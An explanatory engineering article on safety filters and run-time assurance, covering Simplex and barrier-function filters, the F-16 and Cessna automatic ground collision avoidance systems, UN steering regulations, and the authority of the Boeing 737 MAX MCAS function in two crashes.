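Simplex doesn't intervene in the primary controller's commands until the last moment, when it switches entirely to the backup. In a car, this means driving normally and then suddenly braking as hard as possible. A filter can instead change each command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe, usually with a control barrier function.

Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive in every state the filter may allow and negative in all others. The filter requires that

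dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is zero, at the edge of the set, h may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross the edge. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than αh. With α = 1 per second, the machine may use up its margin at a rate of at most 100% of what is left per second, so the margin shrinks more and more slowly and never runs out. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set offers at least one command that meets this condition and that the actuators can deliver.

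Given the primary controller's command u₀, the filter then solves an optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u₀)² over all available commands u for which dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The answer is u₀ if it meets the condition, and otherwise the nearest command that does. For many machines, the command appears linearly in the equations of motion, so the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

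For the braking car, the recovery margin in metres can serve as h:

h = d − v²/(2b).

If u is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, this margin changes at the rate derived in the previous section:

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b).

The condition therefore becomes v(1 + u/b) ≤ αh. Dividing by v and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from the wall, with b = 8 m/s², then h is 20 m. If α is 0.5 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 8 × (0.5 − 1) = −4 m/s², so the car must already brake with at least half its full strength. If α is 1, the limit is zero and the car may hold its speed. Full braking, u = −b, meets the condition in every recoverable state, so the optimisation always has a solution in those states.

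The table compares these filters with Simplex for a car at 20 m/s whose engine can deliver 4 m/s². Each entry is the highest acceleration that the filter permits, in m/s²:

| Distance to the wall | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 m | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 35 m | −6 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

All four filters require full braking at 25 m, but they differ in how early they start braking and how gradually they increase it. With α = 1, a driver who tries to hold 20 m/s from 45 m feels no braking at first, then about 4.6 m/s² after one second and 6.2 m/s² after two. The Simplex filter doesn't brake for the first second, then brakes at 8 m/s².

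For the car, h includes the stopping distance because using the distance d to the wall alone would restrict no command. The rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain u. Hobbs and colleagues describe extensions of the method for such functions. For other machines, the hard part is finding a large set in which a safe command always exists, which the previous section dealt with. With an explicit formula for such a set, a barrier filter needs no backup controller in principle, but Hobbs and colleagues advise having one in case the optimisation finds no solution or something unforeseen pushes the machine out of the set.

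### Conservatism, chattering and computing cost

Jäger and colleagues compared barrier filters and Simplex with two alternatives, blending and online reachability. A blending filter mixes the commands of the primary and backup controllers, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. A reachability filter computes at every step all the states the machine might soon reach. The comparison is useful for choosing among the four methods, but it is based on a literature review, not on tests on the same machine, and the team used it to justify their own Simplex design.

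Simplex needs the least computation at run time, provided that the engineers have worked out the backup's set in advance. The decision module then only has to look up whether a state is in the set. A barrier filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. This is quick for a quadratic program, but if the command enters the equations nonlinearly, it is hard to guarantee that the computer will finish in time. Conflicting constraints or actuator limits can also leave the problem without a solution. Online reachability needs the most computation. Black-Box Simplex also does some of this work at run time because it checks whole plans as the machine runs.

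The methods are harder to rank by conservatism. A Simplex filter intervenes as late as its set allows, but a set computed in advance for all conditions may be much too small. Reachability filters avoid this problem by considering only the present situation, but their approximation errors eventually build up and cause early interventions. Barrier filters begin to intervene well inside the set, as the car example shows. For this reason, they were slightly more conservative than the Simplex filters when Hobbs and colleagues drove a simulated object towards an obstacle. A larger α reduces the difference but makes corrections more abrupt. Blending can also be conservative. Two sensible commands may combine into a bad one, for instance if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. Proving that this never happens may require giving the backup control early.

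Simplex filters and barrier filters can both chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the set. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chattering to Simplex, where it can wear out actuators and annoy passengers, and recommend barrier filters as the smooth alternative. Jäger and colleagues, however, list it among the weaknesses of barrier filters. Both accounts can be right because a barrier filter's corrections are smooth if its state estimate is exact, but its constraint can switch on and off repeatedly when measurements near the edge are noisy. A Simplex filter can avoid chattering by returning control late, as the rover's does, but the machine then spends more time under its backup.

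Jäger and colleagues tested their Simplex design on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path while they injected faults into its primary controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as their proof, predicting one 0.05 s step ahead kept the robot within 0.98 m of its path. On the real robot, one-step prediction failed in every configuration, and the largest deviation was over 11 m. Ten-step prediction mostly worked, but the robot stayed within the limit in every configuration only with fifteen steps (0.75 s), when its largest deviation was 0.68 m. Predicting further ahead makes the backup controller take over earlier, which leaves room for wheel slip and delays that are not in the model. The team had to find this margin by experiment because their proof did not account for those effects.

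### A standard for unmanned aircraft

Aviation authorities expect evidence that software does what its requirements say and nothing else. Engineers normally provide it by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and showing that their tests exercise all of the code. Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace explains that neither method works for a neural network, because the code that runs it is short and general, and its behavior depends on millions of numbers that appear in no requirement. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) proposes accepting that the network may behave unexpectedly and proving that the architecture around it keeps such behavior from affecting safety.

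ASTM's standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, takes this approach. It describes ways to keep an aircraft's flight within safe bounds when the aircraft relies on "complex functions", a term that Cofer reads as including neural networks. The first version, F3269-17, follows the Simplex architecture, and Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version also allows other kinds of filter. Cofer says the long-term aim is to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration that an aircraft built to the standard does not need a new certificate whenever its maker improves the complex function.

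The architecture in the standard can contain several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. This makes the decision module harder to verify, because two dangers may arise at once. One existing design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft using this design might enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. A single backup that accounts for all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs much more to develop.

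Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network helped to steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Three conventional programs estimated the same distance independently, one from satellite navigation, one by detecting the painted line in the images and one from the aircraft's measured accelerations. The system monitored the network using whichever of the three was most reliable at the moment, and predicted where the aircraft would be if it stopped. It could then command normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

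Slowing down is an intermediate response that plain Simplex lacks. It shortens the stopping distance, which enlarges the set of recoverable states, and it gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. An aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard, so avoiding unnecessary halts was one of the safety goals.

To provoke mistakes, the team tested one network, trained only on morning images, at four in the afternoon and another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates or numbers of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it does. He also questions whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because satellite navigation provides the same information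 more simply. A network whose task has no simpler solution would be harder to supervise.

### Commands that are safe but lose the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, for example by missing a required stop or running out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the decision module's test to cover such failures. Each mission has checkpoints, a goal, restricted zones and a limited budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if it would lead to a dangerous state or one from which the car could no longer complete its mission.

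They tested each method in 108 runs of a highway simulator, inserting faults into the commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. Without a filter, 44% of the missions succeeded. A Simplex filter that checked only driving safety did not change this rate, because the faulty commands did not endanger the car. With the new monitor, 73% succeeded. A simpler monitor that checked only the current state of the mission detected many of the faults, but usually too late, so its success rate was still 44%. The filter for the car in front of the wall would also act too late if it tested the present state instead of the next one.

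More than a quarter of the missions still failed. Part of the difficulty is that braking keeps the car away from the wall for good, but no equivalent action keeps a mission achievable. A car that stops will never reach its next checkpoint. The fallback in these tests slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which protected the car but did not ensure that it could still complete the mission. The Simplex induction needs a backup that never takes the system out of the set, so it does not apply here. A guarantee may be possible for simpler tasks. One version of the component-based Simplex design for the small rover guarantees that the rover visits all its destinations within a fixed time.

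## When should an automatic recovery system take over?

A filter of the Simplex type waits until the last moment at which its backup can still prevent harm. When the primary controller is a person, timing also matters because people turn off a system that keeps interrupting them needlessly. The US Air Force and its partners worked on this problem for nearly three decades with the F-16 fighter. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter whose primary controller is the pilot and whose backup is an autopilot that pulls the aircraft away from the ground.

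### Warnings that pilots switched off

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain, and it accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems before Auto GCAS, with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already named false warnings as the technology's main weakness.

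An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, even a well-timed one. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and a diving fighter can hit the ground long before that.

An automatic recovery system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro reports that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data in 2003 and found that nobody had calculated accidents per hour flown. Once he had the flight hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

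### Predicting the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the navigation system locates the aircraft on the map, and a computer keeps checking whether a recovery would still work. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by the project's manager at NASA, sets out the steps:

1. The computer lays a scan pattern, such as a fan, over the surrounding terrain and collects the heights inside it.
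2. It divides the pattern into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery now. The aircraft first carries on for a short delay, then rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal load) and climbs away. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, the stores under its wings and the available thrust.
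4. If the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

Keeping only the highest points is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it were directly ahead. The method also evaluates only one manoeuvre, so a pilot who means to turn away from a ridge at the last moment may get an unnecessary automatic pull-up. Fighters climb well enough for a single manoeuvre to be practical, but Burns suggested that a heavily loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it.

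Before the system acts, converging arrowheads appear on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. The pilot can override the recovery or add to it by pulling harder. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three design criteria for a collision avoidance system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions.

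According to Shapiro, doing no harm means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger. Skoog says the system should manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse, so it checks the integrity of its data before acting. The system may therefore do nothing in a real emergency if its data look doubtful. But a missed rescue leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system, while a false one can kill somebody who was safe. A sudden pull-up in close formation could hit another aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of an automatic function acting on a false reading.

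The second criterion protects the aircraft's mission. Fighter pilots fly low, dive at targets and manoeuvre hard near the ground. A system that put collision avoidance above everything else could keep them at high altitude, but it would save few lives because pilots would disable it, as they had disabled the warnings. Ranking the pilot's freedom above collision avoidance can therefore prevent more collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided nuisance activations and flew recoveries the way they would have.

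### Measuring the margin in seconds

The system has to act late enough to stay out of the pilot's way, but early enough to recover the aircraft. The testers measured lateness by available reaction time, the time left before a recovery would start too late. They used this instead of height above the ground because the same height can be enough to recover from one dive but not from another.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ towards flat ground, with its wings already level, and pulls up immediately at a load of n times its weight without changing speed. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is

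(v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

Subtracting this from the current height and dividing by the rate of descent, v sin γ, gives the available reaction time. For a 5 g pull-up from a dive that has reached 600 m above the ground, the results are:

| Dive angle | Speed | Height lost in the pull-up | Available reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 200 m/s | 61 m | 7.9 s |
| 60° | 200 m/s | 480 m | 0.7 s |
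| 60° | 250 m/s | 750 m | none |

A warning that always sounded at 600 m would annoy the first pilot and come too late for the third. The F-22 fighter nevertheless uses a preset altitude. Its programme office adopted the automatic recovery without the terrain scan.

Burns's team had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles to find out when they would pull up on their own. The pilots did not want to let their available reaction time fall below about 1.5 seconds. The team therefore set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained. A pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would already have pulled up by then, so there is good reason to assume that something is wrong.

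The setting leaves little room for error. In the 60° dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft falls 43 m in 0.25 seconds and 139 m in 0.8 seconds. The combined error from the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the autopilot's flying has to be smaller than that distance. Measuring these errors was a main aim of the flight tests.

The testers approached the ground in stages. They simulated every run first and began flying with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. For selected runs they reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room monitored the aircraft's altitude, speed, dive angle and bank angle and could call off a run, in which case the crew pulled out themselves. Because the margin used in service is shorter than 1.5 seconds, these runs could not directly demonstrate a recovery at that setting. The testers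 also used the runs to validate the simulation they relied on for predictions.

The tests covered dives of up to 90° and recoveries from inverted flight. By the time testing ended in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro.

### The rescue of May 2016 and the record since

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its operational F-16s in 2014. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot training over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude, and his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times to recover. At about the third order, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

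The student told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. The automatic recovery was already under way by then. The instructor did not know whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft until they watched the recording.

When the latest confirmed rescue was in July 2020, AFRL had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved. Its newer count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither of the two higher counts is dated. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and all three pilot counts already exceed that.

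Some of these pilots might have survived without Auto GCAS. The first pilot it was credited with saving also pulled back on the stick, at 7 g, and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone. Still, Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, considers ground collisions "essentially solved" for the F-16s that carry the system, after six warning systems had made no difference. The F-35 received the system in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing it on two of its aircraft types.

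### A version for light aircraft

Small private aircraft could benefit even more. Researchers at the University of Tulsa estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, or about 110 deaths a year. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, evaluated a version that NASA had designed and adapted for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft.

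The Cessna version predicts three recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one of them would still clear the ground by at least 50 feet, and flies that one when its clearance is about to drop below 50 feet. With three options, the system can wait longer than it could with one.

The researchers measured protection by simulating 64,493 random flight conditions over southern California, with one autopilot steering the aircraft towards the ground and another flying the recovery. The system activated in 49,804 runs and saved the aircraft in 98.45% of them. The other 771 ended in a collision, many at very low speed over mountains, where a Cessna can barely climb.

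The result may somewhat overstate how well the system performs. The researchers had tuned its predictions to the same autopilot that flew the recoveries, and every simulated aircraft carried one pilot and no passengers. In separate tests, the predictions became less accurate with heavier loads, especially in left turns.

To test for nuisance activations, the researchers replayed position and speed data broadcast by Cessna 172s during real flights and checked when the system would have taken over. The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours from January to April 2021. The system would have intervened at least once in 34% of the segments, although none of these flights had ended in a collision. It would have activated 6,757 times in total, or about twice per flight hour.

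Activations would far outnumber the accidents the system is meant to prevent. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) puts the fatal accident rate in general aviation at about one per 100,000 flight hours. If the system prevented 26% of those accidents, it would prevent about one every 390,000 hours. At two activations per hour, pilots would experience nearly 800,000 activations for each fatal accident prevented. The replay probably exaggerates the number, because a recorded pilot cannot respond to an activation by flying differently, but even a hundredth as many activations would be hard for pilots to tolerate.

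Most of the activations happened near airports. An aircraft about to land is descending towards the ground, and its position and speed do not show that the pilot intends to touch down. The F-16's designers could use the gap between the 1.5-second mark, when pilots pull up, and the moment when recovery becomes impossible. A normal landing has no such gap, because the pilot deliberately uses up the whole margin.

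NASA's designers had therefore blocked activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the recordings from March 2021, this reduced the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%. Hook and colleagues traced much of the remaining problem to these causes:

- The rectangles were too narrow, so the system activated just outside them as aircraft lined up to land.
- Student pilots practised touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again at once, and some triggered the system on lap after lap.
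- Errors in the recorded position made aircraft appear to be beside the runway when they were on it.
- Pilots practised emergency landings in places that were not on the list of runways.

In the simulations, most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the required 50 feet, which means the system tended to act too early. Its predicted paths ran below the true ones, and its compressed terrain map showed the ground about 15 feet too high in most places. Both errors make collisions less likely, but they also add nuisance activations.

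The 34% figure is uncertain. The recordings did not include the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers estimated it, and they left out the wind. They also judged some activations during emergency landing practice to be justified. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental version of the NASA system on a real aircraft and reported few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61 hours, including flights near airports. At two activations per hour, they would have had about 120. The sample is small and the software version was different, but such a large gap suggests that the problem is not inherent in automatic recovery for light aircraft.

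Hook and colleagues suggest blocking activations within a set distance of any airstrip. This would prevent many nuisance activations, but it would also remove protection from aircraft that really are about to crash near an airport. The researchers accept that a better balance may require giving up some protection, but more accurate position data and predictions could reduce nuisance activations without doing so.

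### Recoveries that pilots accept

Altunkaya and Özkol approach the problem from the pilot's point of view. They call a recovery free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive", and they define both terms mathematically. A timely recovery brings the aircraft exactly as close to the ground as the safety buffer allows. An aggressive recovery holds at least one control command at its permitted maximum or minimum until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. If the system begins early and pulls gently, the pilot may feel that it interfered for no reason, since a later and harder pull would have worked as well.

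An ordinary control barrier function makes early, gradual corrections, which may suit the passengers of a car but not a fighter pilot. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore adjust how the barrier responds to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, so that it intervenes later and harder. A second filter keeps the recovery within the aircraft's limits, for example by preventing the pull-up from causing a stall. The method saves computation because it does not need to predict the whole recovery path in flight.

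In simulations with an F-16 model, the method prevented a collision in 849 of 850 random dives, with no nuisance activations under the study's definition. Since every run began with a dive, the result is evidence that the system can time a recovery well. It provides little evidence of how often the system would interrupt an ordinary landing, where the Cessna version had most of its problems.

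## How much authority should an automatic function have?

Auto GCAS is a backup for a human pilot. In many other machines, such as cars that keep themselves in their lane, an automatic function does the work and a person is supposed to step in when it goes wrong. That person may be slow or inattentive, so engineers have to limit what the function can do before anyone responds. Even if the function gives its worst possible command and holds it until someone stops it, the system must still be recoverable.

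Under this rule, a function may have a lot of authority if someone can stop it quickly or if there is plenty of room to recover. Auto GCAS can safely pull up at 5 g partly because it does so for only a few seconds.

### Steering out of a lane

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is driving in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.85 m on each side. A fault then makes the lane-keeping system steer towards the edge. If the sideways acceleration is a, the car moves ½at² sideways in t seconds. It therefore uses up a margin m after

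t = √(2m/a).

With a margin of 0.85 m, the car leaves its lane after about 0.75 s at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and after about 1.3 s at 1 m/s².

The driver has to act sooner than that. By the time the driver starts to correct, the car is moving sideways and needs room to straighten out, just as the car in front of the wall needs room to stop. After T seconds its sideways speed is aT. If the driver steers back with an acceleration of c, the car drifts a further (aT)²/(2c) before the sideways movement ends. It stays in its lane only if

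½aT² + (aT)²/(2c) ≤ m.

The table assumes that the driver steers back at 3 m/s²:

| Sideways acceleration caused by the fault | Car leaves the lane after | Driver must start correcting within |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.75 s | 0.53 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.92 s | 0.71 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.30 s | 1.13 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.84 s | 1.71 s |

The time to leave the lane varies inversely with the square root of the acceleration, so reducing the system's authority gives the driver relatively little extra time. Halving the acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s² adds only 0.4 s. For a driver who needs 1.5 s to react, the system could have no more than about 0.6 m/s².

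Engineers can also limit how quickly the acceleration builds up (jerk). If the acceleration can grow by only 5 m/s² every second, it takes 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s², and the car leaves its lane after 1.03 s instead of 0.75 s. For a function limited to 1 m/s², the same jerk limit delays the lane departure by only 0.1 s, so limiting jerk helps most when the function has the most authority.

### Legal limits on driver assistance

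Many countries approve steering systems under *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which allows a lane-keeping system to produce a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in cars and 2.5 m/s² in buses and heavy lorries. The sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. An automatic lane change may add at most 1 m/s² to the acceleration caused by the curve of the road. The system must cancel the lane change if the driver is not holding the wheel when the manoeuvre starts.

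Drivers must be able to override automatic steering with a force of no more than 50 N, roughly the weight of five litres of water. An early draft only required systems to suppress "excessive intervention". OICA, the international organisation of vehicle manufacturers, asked for measurable thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). OICA and CLEPA, the association of parts suppliers, then tested the 50 N limit in a bench study. All participants agreed they could easily handle this force.

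The study supports 50 N as a limit on effort, but it does not show that drivers will react in time. A person at a test bench expects the wheel to pull, unlike a driver on a motorway. In the inequality above, the force limit helps ensure that the driver can achieve the correction c, but it has no direct effect on the reaction time T.

That time is likely to depend on where the driver's hands are. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) tested 61 people on a closed track at up to 110 km/h, in a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype system that could steer without the driver's hands on the wheel. Hand position significantly affected how well the drivers could control hazards caused by the automated steering. Yet Regulation 79 allows a lane-keeping system to wait up to 15 seconds before it warns a driver who has let go of the wheel, and the driver would be less able to control a fault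 during that time.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers newer systems that assist with steering and speed together. It came into force in September 2024 with the same ceilings of 3 and 2.5 m/s². It also requires manufacturers to design the system so that the driver can control the effects of its actions, including when it fails or switches off, and to allow for the driver's reaction time.

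The regulation suggests several ways to achieve this, each affecting a different term of the inequality. Limiting the steering output reduces a, changing the car's position in the lane can increase m on the more dangerous side, and monitoring the driver helps keep T short.

The broader requirement is needed because the ceiling alone does not make a fault controllable. If a system wrongly commanded 3 m/s² on a straight road, the driver would have about half a second to respond. That much acceleration is useful mainly in bends, so a manufacturer could allow it there and set a lower limit on straight roads.

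Regulation 171 also recognises that reaction time can change as a system improves. The better it works, the more drivers trust it and the less closely they supervise it. A manufacturer that measures reaction times with new users may therefore underestimate how long experienced users take to react.

In March 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted *UN R79* (2025), an amendment that allows countries to approve automated vehicles without manual controls. Nobody in such a vehicle can override a wrong steering command, so another automatic system has to stop it.

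### How MCAS gained its authority

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps push the nose up or down. Pilots can also move the stabiliser, which is called trimming, using electric switches on the control wheel. They pull or push the control column to move the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser.

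According to the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because, in tight turns and close to a stall, the plane's engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. The engines are larger than those on the previous model and are mounted higher and further forward. MCAS tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder to raise it.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It later extended the function to lower speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not update the safety assessment in time. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a 0.6-degree command lasts about two seconds and a 2.5-degree command about nine.

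The 2.5-degree limit applied only to each command. MCAS moved the stabiliser when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position.

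These movements could add up if the pilots did not fully reverse them. If the pilots undid 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees further nose-down after five rounds than at the start.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing removed this protection for MCAS because it was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

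### The pilots' reactions in the two accidents

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design must have. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. Pilots then evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

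Boeing's rating depended on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and immediately trim against it. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would treat it as a "runaway stabiliser" and turn off the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

Boeing's simulator tests made an unintended MCAS movement easier to handle than it would be in flight. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

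On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, traced this to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Soon after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS acted again about five seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This kept MCAS from acting, because it works only with the flaps retracted, but Boeing had not told pilots about the function.

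When the crew retracted the flaps, the movements resumed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The FAA initially concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. It ordered airlines to use a revised procedure but allowed this type of aircraft to keep flying.

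On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain began trimming against the movement, but he only partly reversed it. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. He fully reversed the second movement, but not what remained of the first. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, as the revised procedure required.

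The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots had used against it. The stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the trim motor was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

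The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. But slow reactions do not fully explain the accidents, since the Lion Air crew responded to more than 20 commands and the Ethiopian crew appear to have found the right switches. Under the rule linking authority to reaction time, resisting a command therefore does not count as stopping a function that can issue another. Even turning the function off is not enough if its earlier commands have left the aircraft in a state the crew cannot recover from.

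### Limiting the total effect

Boeing's redesign kept the largest single movement at 2.5 degrees. It changed what could trigger MCAS and how much its movements could add up to:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement per activation | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| Angle-of-attack sensors | Uses one | Compares two and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repeated activation | Possible five seconds after the pilots release the trim switches | Only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
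| Limit on the total | None within MCAS | 2.5° per high-angle event, and no movement past a reference position |

Comparing the two sensors would have prevented both accident sequences, since their readings differed by about 20 degrees in one and 59 in the other. The threshold for disagreement has to be well above zero because two working sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can briefly differ. An error below the threshold could still go undetected, and both sensors could be wrong in the same way, so the redesign also needs the limits on movement.

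If the pilots trim during an activation, MCAS pauses and may then continue, but only with what remains of the original 2.5 degrees, because using the trim switches no longer gives it a new allowance. MCAS can act again after the angle of attack has fallen, so the limit per event would not by itself stop the effects of repeated false events from adding up.

The limit on the stabiliser's position covers that case by stopping MCAS before the stabiliser reaches a position from which the pilots could no longer control pitch with the column alone. This limit depends on the aircraft's state, just as the car's highest safe speed depends on its distance from the wall.

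If each command can move a control surface by at most D, n commands can move it by up to nD. If the pilots can compensate for a total movement of S, keeping D below S protects them from the first command, but only a limit on the total movement protects them from repeated commands. Even the original 0.6-degree version of MCAS could have moved the stabiliser by 3 degrees in five activations.

The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The review found another very unlikely failure, in a flight control computer, that still required a quick response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers' commands and blocks incorrect ones.

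A panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification also examined the redesign. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found it safe and compliant with the rules, after Boeing and the FAA had completed a list of further checks and changes. The panel was not fully independent, because the FAA had appointed it, but its work included simulator tests as well as a review of Boeing's documents.

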